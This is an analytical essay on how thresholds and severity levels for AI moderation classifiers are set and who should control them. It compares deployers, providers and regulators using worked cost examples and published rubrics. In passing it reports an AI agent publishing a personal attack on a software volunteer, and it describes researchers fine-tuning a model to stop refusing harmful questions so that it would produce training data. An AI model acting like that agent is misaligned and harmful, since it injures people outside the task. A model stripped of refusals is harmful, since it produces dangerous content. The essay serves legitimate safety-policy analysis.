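Elkan (2001) derived this standard result in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* from the more general rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. Under that rule, it can be right to act as if something is true when it probably isn't. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

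Suppose the deployer of a children's game considers a miss 20 times as bad as a wrongful block. The game's cutoff is then 1/21, or about 0.05. For an office chatbot whose deployer considers a miss only twice as bad as a wrongful block, the cutoff is 1/3, or about 0.33. The message from the first section about knowing which bus someone takes has a harm probability of 0.3, so the game should block it and the chatbot should narrowly allow it. If a wrongful block counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss in the game is 6 for allowing the message and 0.7 for blocking it. In the chatbot, it is 0.6 for allowing the message and 0.7 for blocking it.

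The cutoff depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful block. A deployer has to decide how many wrongful blocks it would accept to prevent one miss, but it doesn't have to put a dollar value on a threat or an annoyed customer.

The invented figures from the first section, for 1,000 messages of which 100 are harmful, illustrate the drawbacks of a shared threshold. This example adds a third deployer, which runs a writing tool for crime novelists and for which a wrongful block is twice as bad as a miss.

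| Deployer | Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrongful block | Total at low threshold | Total at medium | Total at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's game | 20 | 1 | **220** | 430 | 1,005 |
| Office chatbot | 2 | 1 | 130 | **70** | 105 |
| Novelists' tool | 1 | 2 | 245 | 80 | **60** |

All three use the same classifier on the same messages, and each does best at a different threshold. If the provider fixed the threshold at medium for everyone, losses would nearly double for the game and rise by a third for the novelists' tool.

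Outside fiction, too, a wrongful block can be worse than a miss. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) assumes that wrongly flagging a good edit is worse than missing a bad one, and tests weighting the first error from 1 to 50 times as heavily as the second. At a ratio of 30, the formula gives a cutoff of about 0.97. At higher ratios, the best cutoff in practice was 1, and the classifier was no longer useful for telling good edits from bad.

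Wikipedia's current anti-vandalism tool leaves the choice to the people affected by both missed vandalism and wrongful reversals. Lo and Walton (2024), in *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development*, describe the tool, which automatically undoes edits likely to be vandalism. Each language edition decides whether to adopt it, and that edition's administrators can change the settings or turn it off. Editors can compare its judgements with their own in a spreadsheet before adopting it, and can see its estimated rate of wrongful reversals afterwards. The plan in Wikimedia Phabricator's *How will communities configure Automoderator?* included a choice of caution level, a threshold that users could fine-tune, and a log-only mode.

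The formula assumes that p is correct for the deployer's own traffic. Elkan showed how to adjust a probability when the share of positive cases changes. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on test data in which half the messages are harmful. In a product where one message in ten is harmful, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about a 0.31 probability of harm, provided that each kind of message looks much the same in both places. The office chatbot, with its cutoff of 0.33, should let that message through. So even deployers who agree on how bad each kind of error is may need different cutoffs on the provider's score.

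Poor calibration can eliminate the benefit. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) applies the formula to medical screening, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 1/3 reduced the expected loss by 17.4%, because it caught a group of patients whose true probability of disease was 0.40. An overconfident model gave the same patients a score of 0.229, which is below both cutoffs, so lowering the cutoff no longer helped.

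### When harm comes in levels

The formula treats every miss as equally bad. In Elkan's credit card example, the loss from a miss varies, because a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment. On his figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%.

The same reasoning applies to severity levels. Suppose a classifier gives a message a 0.50 chance of being safe, 0.30 of being low severity, 0.15 of medium and 0.05 of high. Suppose also, for simplicity, that blocking any message does 3 units of harm. The deployer should block the message if the expected harm of allowing it is more than 3.

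One deployer puts the cost of letting each level through at 0, 1, 5 and 50. Its expected harm is

(0.50 × 0) + (0.30 × 1) + (0.15 × 5) + (0.05 × 50) = 3.55

so it should block. A second deployer is more relaxed about the lower levels and puts the costs at 0, 0, 1 and 50. Its expected harm is

(0.50 × 0) + (0.30 × 0) + (0.15 × 1) + (0.05 × 50) = 2.65

so it should allow the message. The two deployers agree about how bad high-severity content is. They disagree only about mild and moderate material, and that is enough to reverse the decision.

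The severity scale can't supply these costs, since its levels are only ranks, so each deployer has to assign its own.

If the service returns only the most likely level, both deployers see "safe", and no threshold on that label will make the first deployer block the message. A second message, with chances of 0.50 safe, 0.30 low, 0.20 medium and none of high, also comes back as "safe", but the first deployer should allow this one because its expected harm is only 1.30. The deployer needs the chance of each level to tell the two messages apart, so providers should return those chances if deployers are to choose well.

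### Deployers who write the policy

Changing a threshold affects every message in a category. A game studio that loosens its filter for dangerous content to allow a villain's dialogue will also let through more real threats between players. A written policy can separate the two by describing how they differ.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says, "The developer always decides what policy to use". An ordinary classifier learns only from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to a set of rules, so changing the rules means retraining it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a deployer can change the rules by editing the text of the policy. A gaming forum could use it to look for posts about cheating, and a review site could use it to look for reviews that seem fake. OpenAI uses a similar tool on its own products. It often launches a model under a strict policy and adjusts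 the policy as it learns more about the risks, which is much the same freedom that deployers are asking for.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system in which every request can carry its own list of forbidden categories and its own sensitivity setting between 0 and 1. A company could then use one classifier for both a homework helper and a tool for its lawyers.

Letting deployers choose works only if the classifier follows the policy they write. Hoover and colleagues tested LlamaGuard3, which accepts custom harm definitions, on policies written for particular businesses. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 13.1%, where 100% is perfect. One explanation, from *SingGuard* (2026), is that classifiers learn to match surface features of a text to a fixed label, so adding a new policy to the prompt may not change the answer. Its developers trained their model on the same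 content under different policies, relabeling the content for each policy.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *SafePyramid*. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to list exactly which rules the conversation had broken. GPT-5.5 got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules were exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% in the same three settings.

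Exact matching is a strict standard. A typical conversation broke five or six rules, and a deployer that blocks on any violation needs the model to find only one of them. But exceptions are a large part of why a deployer would write its own policy, and gpt-oss-safeguard scored only 2.0% on policies with exceptions. Its score rose to 42.3% when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context already sorted, but this took many more calls to the model.

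For now, classifiers don't always follow the policies deployers write. A common mistake, which even GPT-5.5 sometimes made, was to treat a quoted or negated statement as though the speaker endorsed it. A clinic could write "allow clinical notes that record suicidal thoughts or their absence" and still find some of its psychiatric notes blocked. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power.

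### Harm to people outside the product

The main objection to letting deployers choose is that they will count their own losses and ignore everyone else's. Suppose a gossip forum loses 2 for each threat it lets through, because a few users leave, and 1 for each harmless post it blocks. It does best by blocking posts that score above 0.33. But the person who receives a threat loses another 18, so the total loss is 20 and the cutoff should be 0.05. The forum therefore lets through posts scoring between 0.05 and 0.33 that should be blocked. Better data wouldn't help, because the forum has correctly worked out what is best for itself.

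Supporters of deployer choice can reply that wrongful blocks hurt outsiders too. A patient suffers if the clinical record is incomplete, and readers lose a migrant's story if a filter blocks it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues more generally that withholding permissible information may keep people from recognising a danger or finding a remedy. Counting outsiders therefore doesn't always make the right threshold stricter. If they lose 9 from each wrongful block as well as 18 from each miss, the total losses are 10 and 20, and the cutoff is back at 0.33.

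The provider gets much of the blame when its model produces something terrible, while the clinic is harmed most when a note is blocked. A provider that sets one threshold for everyone is therefore likely to block too much in places like the clinic. It also knows less than the deployer about who the outsiders are.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues suggest a way for someone outside the deployer to check its choices without imposing a uniform threshold. Authorised people at the deployer, such as its safety staff, submit a description of what they want to allow. The provider reviews the description and changes it where necessary before supplying a model adapted to it. Ordinary users can't alter the description. A reviewer could refuse the gossip forum's cutoff for threats and still approve the game studio's cutoff for violence. This depends on the provider having enough staff and being willing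 to refuse a paying customer, and a deployer can avoid the review by downloading an open-weight model.

The reply works well for the clinic, the survey company and the novelists, where a miss puts few outsiders at risk. It is much weaker where a miss could gravely harm someone who has no dealings with the deployer.

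## The case for limits that deployers cannot change

The gossip forum in the last section chose the cutoff that was best for itself and still let through threats that harmed their targets far more than they harmed the forum. Supporters of fixed limits think cases like this are common enough that deployers shouldn't control the whole decision. They have four main arguments, which don't all support the same kind of limit.

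### When each party can point to another

Suppose a player in an online game receives a threat that the filter should have stopped. The studio that runs the game truthfully says that the classifier scored the message low, and the classifier's provider truthfully says that the studio chose the threshold.

The first argument is that when several parties each make part of a decision, each can blame the others. They then have less reason to take care, and the victim has nobody to hold to account. One party should therefore control at least a minimum level of blocking, and the provider is the obvious choice because it supplies all the deployers.

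Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where many officials contribute to each policy. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily, and he rejected the two usual answers of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole.

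In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson argued that ignorance is a poor excuse for common kinds of failure, because competent officials should expect them. A studio should know that every classifier misses some threats, even if it couldn't have predicted this miss. He also suggested describing a failure narrowly. It should be possible to find out who raised the threshold in March, even if nobody can say who is responsible for "harassment in the game".

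Cloud services make the problem harder. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that a software company used to combine a product's parts into one whole. Now each supplier runs its part on its own computers and lets others connect to it, so usually nobody controls the entire product.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. Most accepted that AI could do harm but tended to think preventing it was somebody else's job. One, who built translation demos, said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another, whose work was more general, compared himself to someone who makes the machines that make pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was describing how he saw his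 job rather than making excuses. If so, a warning about ethics probably wouldn't change much.

More recent work reaches similar conclusions. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor record-keeping makes it hard to find where a failure occurred or who could fix it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try. Their main example is an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a software library. The person running the agent was not identified for more than a week.

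That conclusion fits anonymous operators better than it fits most deployers. A studio that buys moderation from Microsoft has an account and a contract, and courts have jurisdiction over both companies. There is also little evidence about how these business relationships work, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes, and none of Widder and Nafus's published examples is about setting a moderation threshold.

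### Whether sharing responsibility weakens it

The first argument is strongest if each party becomes less responsible as more parties get involved. Indiana University's *Who Is Responsible* illustrates a consequence of that idea with a murderer who recruits a million people to each drop one grain of sand into a pit where the victim is trapped. If people are responsible only in proportion to what they contributed, nobody is significantly to blame for the killing, even though a million people took part.

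Suppose a provider knows that its classifier rates veiled threats as safe and tells nobody, while a studio that uses the classifier has switched its harassment filter off. A veiled threat gets through, and either failure alone would have let it through. If the studio's carelessness halved the provider's responsibility, a provider could reduce its responsibility by finding careless customers.

Sometimes a harmful message gets through only because the provider and the deployer both fail. Suppose the classifier gives a medium score to a threat that should be high under the provider's own rubric, and the studio blocks only high-severity messages although its players are children. Either a correct score or a stricter threshold would have stopped the threat. It is more plausible here that each party is less responsible than if it had caused the harm alone, but there is no agreed way to work out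 how much less. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, argues that the leading theories of causation can't capture the morally important differences between people's contributions.

Neither company needs to know its percentage to know its duty. The provider should score threats accurately and disclose known weaknesses, and the studio should choose a threshold suitable for children. The studio's duty to choose carefully doesn't reduce the provider's duty to test its classifier. But the companies do have to split any compensation. If the victim's losses come to $9,000, their payments should add up to that amount, so the more one company pays, the less the other owes.

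*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that when a company uses AI in regulated work, suppliers who add to a risk should answer for it according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, and that this should not reduce the company's own responsibility.

Thompson's own remedy was to appoint specific people to watch for faults in how an organisation works, so that everyone knows in advance who must answer for them. He admitted the irony that this means "creating more hands", but their duties would be more precise. A studio could name someone to answer for its threshold, and a provider could do the same for its scores. That would deal with much of the many-hands problem while leaving the studio in control of the threshold.

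### Who knows how the classifier fails

The second argument is that choosing a safe threshold requires knowing which harmful messages the classifier misses and which harmless ones it flags. The provider built the classifier and can test it thoroughly, whereas the deployer mostly sees scores. The provider should therefore set at least the minimum level of blocking.

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including ones from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. All five missed too much hate speech that used coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. The services also wrongly flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or using reclaimed slurs. A deployer might not know about these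 errors, because testing only a few obvious insults would not reveal them.

But correcting these errors takes a better classifier. A stricter threshold would catch some of the coded hate speech, but it would also block more of the replies to it, so some of the people the filter is meant to protect would lose more of their own posts. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give more guidance on choosing thresholds and be more open about their services' limitations, which would help deployers choose without taking the choice away.

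The provider may not know about the failures either. Hartmann and colleagues found them without access to the models' inner workings. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a supplier may be unaware of a risk it has created, and that some risks appear only when different companies' systems interact.

Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which a company can't see along its own supply chain the "accountability horizon". The provider often can't see how customers use its service, and the customers can't see how the provider built it. The knowledge argument therefore supports provider control only where context matters little. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case, since hardly any product has a legitimate reason to show them. The argument for provider control is much weaker for violent language, because the provider can't tell whether it comes from a novel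 or a stalker.

### Who gains when less is blocked

The third argument is that a deployer acting in its own interest will block too little, even with perfect information. The deployer earns money from activity on its product, and blocking reduces that activity. Other people suffer much of the harm when the classifier fails to block harmful content.

Experiments provide good evidence that blocking can cost a platform money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). These users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. Their daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). In a separate survey experiment, toxic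 content made people curious, which increased their engagement.

The users who saw less toxic content also posted less of it. That benefits everyone who reads their posts, but the platform doesn't get paid for it.

The gossip forum's best cutoff was 0.33, with a loss of 2 for each miss and 1 for each wrongful block. Suppose each missed threat also brings in 1.5 of advertising revenue because people stay to watch the argument. The forum's loss from each miss then falls to 0.5, and its best cutoff rises to 0.67. If we also count the victim's loss of 18, the best cutoff for everyone together is still about 0.05.

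The argument applies mainly to products that earn more when people spend longer on them. A psychiatric clinic gains nothing from extra time spent arguing, and a bank whose chatbot insults a customer is likely to suffer much of the harm itself. So it supports limits on some kinds of deployer rather than one rule for all.

### Competition between deployers

A deployer that would prefer a strict filter may still choose a loose one because of its rivals. Suppose two forums compete for the same users, and each earns the following monthly profit, depending on which filter each forum chooses.

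| This forum's filter | Profit if the rival is strict | Profit if the rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 6 |
| Loose | 12 | 8 |

A forum earns 2 more with a loose filter than with a strict one, whatever its rival does. Both forums therefore choose loose filters and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both chose strict ones. Since either forum would earn less by tightening its filter alone, the fourth argument is that somebody else should impose a minimum standard, which both forums in this example would welcome.

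The conclusion changes if harassment keeps people online without driving many of them away. If both forums earned 11 with loose filters, neither operator would want a floor. The case for a floor would then rest on the harm to the people who receive the threats.

Users seem willing to switch platforms. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used an extension to hide toxic posts on three platforms, people spent more of their time on platforms the extension didn't cover. A developer told Widder and Nafus that raising ethical questions with every customer would create a bottleneck when "there is already a lot of customers that we are losing". This evidence is indirect, since neither source tracks rival deployers as they change their thresholds.

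Providers also compete for deployers, and one with a strict floor may lose customers to one with a looser floor. The argument therefore supports a rule that covers competing providers better than it supports letting each provider set its own floor.

### Three versions of a fixed limit

"Limits that deployers cannot change" could mean three policies. The provider could set one cutoff for everyone. It could set a minimum and let deployers be stricter, as Google and Microsoft already do for some content. Or a legislature or professional body could set a minimum that both providers and deployers would have to meet.

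| Version | Room for different products | Whose norms apply | Can competing providers loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | None | The provider's | Yes |
| Provider's floor with a range above it | Any stricter setting | The provider's, for the content below the floor | Yes |
| Minimum set by law or a profession | Depends on the rule | A country's or a profession's | No, where the rule applies |

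The single cutoff is the hardest to defend, since the three deployers compared in the last section each did best at a different threshold.

A floor that required only that all three block high-severity content would still let each use its best threshold. Some objections based on context would remain, because police analysts need to read serious threats, and a clinic would still lose any note that the classifier wrongly graded as high.

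A floor also has to be strict enough to change what careless deployers do. For the gossip forum, that means a cutoff of about 0.05. The same floor would wrongly block many messages on the office chatbot, whose best cutoff is 0.33. A floor loose enough for the chatbot would not change what the forum blocks. The provider would therefore need different floors for different kinds of product, or a way to grant exemptions, and it would have to know what each customer's product was for. Cobbe and colleagues found that AI services typically make few checks, if any, on who their customers are and what they intend to do.

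A minimum set by law avoids the objection that a private company is making rules for the public, and providers can't compete by going below it. A professional body could go further and write separate rules for psychiatric records and children's games. But laws change slowly, and a legislature may be as intolerant of some kinds of speech as any company.

A legal minimum can also backfire if it applies to the wrong party. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that builds some safety into a product and a deployer that then adds more. In the simplest version, the two share revenue that rises with the product's total safety, and each one's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

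Suppose two parties split the revenue equally, revenue equals total safety, and each party's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1. Each receives 0.5 in revenue, pays 0.125 in costs and keeps 0.375.

Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to bring total safety to at least 0.8, when the product was already at 1. The provider can now add nothing and leave the deployer to do all the work. The provider keeps 0.4, which is more than before. The deployer receives 0.4, pays 0.32 and keeps 0.08, so it stays in business. The rule has reduced total safety from 1 to 0.8.

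If the regulator instead requires 0.6 from the provider and a total of 1.2, each party adds 0.6, receives 0.6, pays 0.18 and keeps 0.42. The product is safer and both companies are better off, because each can count on the other to add its share.

For moderation, this suggests that a law about deployers' thresholds should come with a standard for the provider's classifier. Otherwise the provider might spend less on accuracy and let deployers make up for it with stricter thresholds and human reviewers. But the simple model assumes that safer products earn more, and the Facebook results suggest the opposite can be true of products funded by advertising. Laufer and colleagues also find that weak rules that apply only to deployers can still backfire in a version of the model where companies invest in performance as well as safety.

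### Objections to a limit set by the provider

A company that sets one cutoff for all its customers applies its own judgement in every country where it does business. Hartmann and colleagues note that what counts as hate speech varies with the community and the speaker. A few large companies also supply much of the market. Cobbe and colleagues name Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and describe their contracts as typically "take-it-or-leave-it", so a small publisher that disagrees with the rubric can't negotiate. This is a strong objection to a single cutoff but a weaker one to a narrow floor, because people in different countries agree more about child abuse than about insults.

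Another objection is that people whose messages get blocked will move to services with no filter. The move to other platforms in the browser experiment makes this plausible, and anyone with the right equipment can run an open-weight model without a filter. The limit may still reduce total harm, depending on who leaves. Suppose it prevents 80% of the harm done by people who stay, while those who leave do twice as much harm as before. Total harm still falls if those who leave caused less than about 44% of it before the limit. But the people most determined to do harm are probably the most likely to leave, so even a few departures could cancel the benefit.

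The provider may also have commercial reasons for its choice. It might set a strict floor to avoid bad publicity or a loose one to attract customers, and neither would necessarily be right for the public. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed an expert on platform self-governance who doubted how far anyone could use a platform's "self-imposed rules" to hold it to account. A provider that publishes its reasons and lets outsiders test its classifier would be easier to trust, but it could still change the floor at any time.

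A fixed limit can make the many-hands problem worse. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that keep extensive control over their services but disclaim responsibility in their contracts for what happens when customers use those services. If such a provider also fixed the threshold, the deployer would have to answer for a decision it could not change, which Nguyen and colleagues call "nominal responsibility". A provider that takes this decision away from deployers should therefore accept responsibility for the resulting errors, including wrongful blocks.

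## How severity levels are defined and assigned

A deployer that blocks everything at medium and above needs to know what counts as medium. That depends on the provider's rubric and on the people or models that labelled the classifier's training examples. If either is unclear, being free to choose the threshold is of little use, because the deployer can't tell what it will block.

### Why a level is needed beside a probability

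Written descriptions of severity levels help a deployer decide what to block. A head teacher, for example, can read a description of "medium" and decide whether pupils should see that content. A deployer could instead block on harm probability alone, but couldn't tell from a cutoff of 0.7 what kind of content will get through. Yin and colleagues add that yes-or-no labels don't show the rules used to assign them, so the same response may be labeled safe in one dataset and unsafe in another.

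A guard model's confidence can be a poor guide to severity. In the team's test set, MD-Judge assigned a probability of "unsafe" of only 0.26 to an answer that praised a white supremacist slogan, though experts had graded the answer at the most severe level. It gave 0.25 to an answer that responded to a question about mass shootings by discussing how to prevent them, and 0.45 to fairly mild advice on editing logos out of images. A deployer that lowered its cutoff enough to block the answer praising the slogan would also block the advice on images.

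### How BingoGuard defines its levels

Yin and colleagues built BingoGuard, which consists of a rubric, a dataset and a guard model. The rubric covers 11 topics, including weapons, privacy and self-harm. In each topic, level 0 is safe and levels 1 to 4 are increasingly severe. The team worked with ethics specialists from companies and universities to choose seven dimensions that affect severity.

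| Dimension | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Educates | Means to cause harm |
| Content | Discusses harmful behaviour | Gives instructions or endorses it |
| Impact | Affects an individual | Affects a group or society |
| Context | Harmful only in some contexts | Harmful in any context |
| Subjectivity | Reports facts | Gives opinions |
| Attitude | Warns against the harm | Supports it |
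| Graphic detail | None | Graphic |

The team then described the levels separately for each topic. For privacy, level 1 covers educational explanations of data leaks, and level 2 covers general information on how to invade someone's privacy. Level 3 covers detailed instructions or real personal details such as identity numbers, and level 4 covers material that could harm a whole group, such as a plan for breaking into a government computer system.

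One dimension can raise a text's severity while another lowers it, and the rubric has no formula for combining them. For example, a news report of a sexual assault may be objective, which lowers its severity, but also graphic, which raises it. The rubric puts such a report at level 3, the same level as instructions for committing the crime. A newspaper and a dating app would probably want to treat those two texts differently.

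Under the rubric, annotators must also choose the lowest plausible level when a text could mean several things. They would probably rate "I know which bus you take. See you there tonight" as safe, because it could come from a friend. The same message could score high under Google's definition of severity.

### Where BingoGuard's labels come from

Training a classifier to recognise severity levels takes many examples of each level, but most language models refuse to write harmful text. Yin and colleagues first retrained a small model on 300 harmful responses so that it would answer harmful questions. Other models then rewrote its answers to fit each of the four harmful levels. Human annotators checked the rewrites and kept those that matched their intended level, leaving 273 to 502 examples per level.

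The team used some of these examples to train a separate text generator for each level. When the level 3 generator wrote a new response, the team labelled it level 3 without a person checking the grade. The final guard model learned to grade severity from 2,600 examples, 540 of which were safe.

This method is inexpensive, but it bases each label on which generator wrote the text rather than on a reader's judgment of its severity. If the level 3 generator writes something vague, the guard model still learns to treat it as level 3. The team acknowledged that some generated responses were harmless. It used three classifiers to look for these in the data for the simpler safe-or-unsafe task, but that check doesn't show whether a harmful response has the right level.

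The test set is more reliable because experts labelled all 988 responses. Of these, 128 are at level 1, 302 at level 2, 299 at level 3 and 259 at level 4. The next table shows the percentage of responses that each model detected as unsafe.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| MD-Judge | 17.2 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
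| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

The low figures for level 1 mostly reflect disagreement about what is harmful, rather than failures. BingoGuard's level 1 for hate includes official statistics and neutral mentions of race or religion, which Microsoft grades as safe. The BingoGuard team left level 1 out of its safe-or-unsafe training because including it made the model worse on other benchmarks. If a deployer that blocked everything above "safe" on Microsoft's scale applied the same rule to BingoGuard's, it would start blocking official statistics such as census figures.

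The results at level 4, the most severe, are more worrying. LlamaGuard3 missed about 64 of the 259 responses at this level, a slightly worse result than at level 3. The team suspects that models trained on datasets with yes-or-no labels are trained on too narrow a range of severity.

Every response in the test set is harmful, so the detection rates don't measure how often a model wrongly blocks harmless ones. A model that labeled every response unsafe would score 100%.

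Assigning the right severity level is harder than detecting harm. GPT-4o, given five worked examples, had an average F1 score of 54.3% across the levels, and BingoGuard had 78.4%. But the test responses came from the same rewriting process as BingoGuard's training examples, so they resemble what it learned from. Ordinary users don't write to fit a rubric, so their messages may be harder to grade.

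### What a medium threshold blocks at Microsoft

Microsoft publishes a much fuller rubric than the one quoted in the first section. For text, it describes four severity levels in each of four categories. The level depends on how graphic the content is, whether the writer intends or endorses harm, and the context, such as fiction, news or medicine. The next table gives examples of what the default threshold should block or allow if the classifier follows the rubric exactly.

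| Category | A medium threshold allows | A medium threshold blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Prejudiced opinions, slurs quoted in research, statements protecting a group | Dehumanising language, denial of well-documented atrocities |
| Sexual | Sex scenes in fiction that are not extremely graphic, accounts of trauma | Explicit descriptions, advertisements for sex toys |
| Violence | Violent fiction that doesn't glorify violence, personal experiences of violence | Historical references to genocide, some instructions for violent acts |
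| Self-harm | Requests for professional help, advice on drastic weight loss | Expressed wishes to self-harm, instructions for self-harm |

The violence row causes the most problems. Medium includes references to the Holocaust, known mass shootings and terrorist groups, even when the writer doesn't endorse them, as well as instructions for attacking people or infrastructure, even when the result could be mass harm. Suppose a textbook publisher wants its AI tutor to discuss the Holocaust but not to explain how to hurt people. A threshold of medium or lower blocks both. A high threshold allows both, though the language model might still refuse to write the instructions.

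Some entries at the high level are broad too. High violence includes content that "references forced labor", with no exception for content that condemns it. It also includes information about the leaders of terrorist groups. Applied literally, the rubric would make even the loosest filter block a newspaper investigation into forced labour.

The publisher could reasonably argue that its lessons are safe, because the safe level for violence covers education, history and the media. But then the same passage belongs at both safe and medium, and Microsoft gives no rule for choosing between them. The hate category has a similar conflict. Microsoft lists statements that protect identity groups under low, but its sample sentence for safe is an objection to police violence against Black people, which is surely a protective statement.

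Insults are also hard to assign to a level. In the full rubric, medium hate includes insults aimed at "individuals or groups", but the sample sentence for low is a plain insult aimed at one person. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* partly clarifies this. It scores "you are an idiot" as 2 (low) and mentions only identity groups in its description of medium insults. On that reading, the resignation letter calling the manager an idiot would not be blocked at the default setting.

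Self-harm is the important category for the psychiatric clinic whose notes Microsoft's filter kept blocking. The rubric lists personal experiences of self-harm under both low and medium severity, and medical content under safe. A note that a patient wants to hurt himself could therefore fit any of the three levels, so the clinic can't tell from the rubric whether a medium threshold is supposed to block it.

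Scoring accounts of violence and instructions for violence on the same scale is partly defensible. Microsoft intends the score to reflect how serious it would be to display the content, and an account of genocide can distress a child even if it encourages nobody to act. But instructions for violence cause most of their harm when someone follows them. Using a single scale means ranking distress against physical danger, and deployers will reasonably disagree about that ranking.

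The classifier may also behave more sensibly than the rubric suggests, since it learned from labelled examples that may have led it to treat textbook passages as safe. A deployer would have to test this, because many of the rubric's distinctions depend on context, and the *Transparency Note* warns that the service "might be unable to analyze content in context".

### Levels based on law or audience

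Singapore's government uses a classifier with a simpler scale. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with six categories, four of which have two levels of harm.

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Discriminatory | Encourages or justifies action against a group |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for minors | Explicit |
| Self-harm | Thoughts of self-harm | Acts of self-harm or suicide |
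| Other misconduct | Socially unacceptable | Illegal |

The insult and violence categories have no severity levels, so text either belongs to the category or doesn't. A game studio couldn't use these labels to allow mild violence and block severe violence, but at least it wouldn't mistake an arbitrary boundary between levels for a meaningful one.

In each category that has levels, the boundary depends mainly on one question, such as whether an activity is illegal. A deployer can understand that more easily than a mixture of tone, setting and graphic detail. However, "illegal" means illegal in Singapore, and the hate category covers only traits that appear in Singapore's constitution or its guidelines on fair employment. Those traits don't include sexual orientation, so abuse aimed at gay people counts as an insult, which has no levels. A deployer in another country therefore couldn't rely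 on the hate threshold to catch it.

LionGuard 2 also returns its scores in a useful form. For each category with levels, it estimates p₁, the probability that the text reaches at least level 1, and p₂, the probability that it reaches level 2. Anything at level 2 has also reached level 1, so p₂ can't be larger than p₁. The chance of each outcome follows by subtraction:

safe = 1 − p₁

level 1 only = p₁ − p₂

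level 2 = p₂

If p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.2, the text has a 0.3 chance of being safe, a 0.5 chance of being level 1 and a 0.2 chance of being level 2. If these probabilities are well calibrated, a deployer can use them directly in the expected-harm calculation from the case for deployer choice.

### Levels based on consequences

Other scales rate severity by real-world consequences. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with three levels of harm. The levels draw on film ratings, disaster management and AI company policy. People can recover from minor harm with simple measures of their own. Moderate harm requires a government or professional agency to step in, and severe harm requires national or international resources.

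Harm has to affect groups to count as severe, so a text that could lead to one person's death is only moderate. A deployer that blocked only severe content, expecting "severe" to include murder, would let through a plan to kill a colleague. Some categories also lack a level, as copyright has no severe level and human trafficking has no minor one.

The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on these labels detected moderate harm most reliably, with an F1 score of 81%, compared with 67% for severe harm and 49% for minor harm. It detected fewer than half of the minor cases, so deployers who set a strict threshold would get less protection than they might expect from the labels.

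*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, uses a scale from 0 to 10. Reversible harm scores 1 to 3, irreversible but non-lethal harm scores 4 to 6, and lethal or catastrophic harm scores 7 to 10. The score depends on the user's intent, even when it is disguised. A neutral history lesson about genocide should therefore score 0 and instructions for a killing at least 7, which would solve the textbook publisher's problem. The scale would help people who receive racist abuse less, since one abusive message might count as minor and reversible.

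*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) grades medical advice from 0 to 5 by what could happen if the patient acted on it. A suggestion to try a saline rinse scores 1, and "stop your insulin" scores 5. Examples like these are easier to apply than words such as "moderate". Whoever assigns the score still has to guess about the reader, because advice to stop insulin is dangerous only to someone who takes it.

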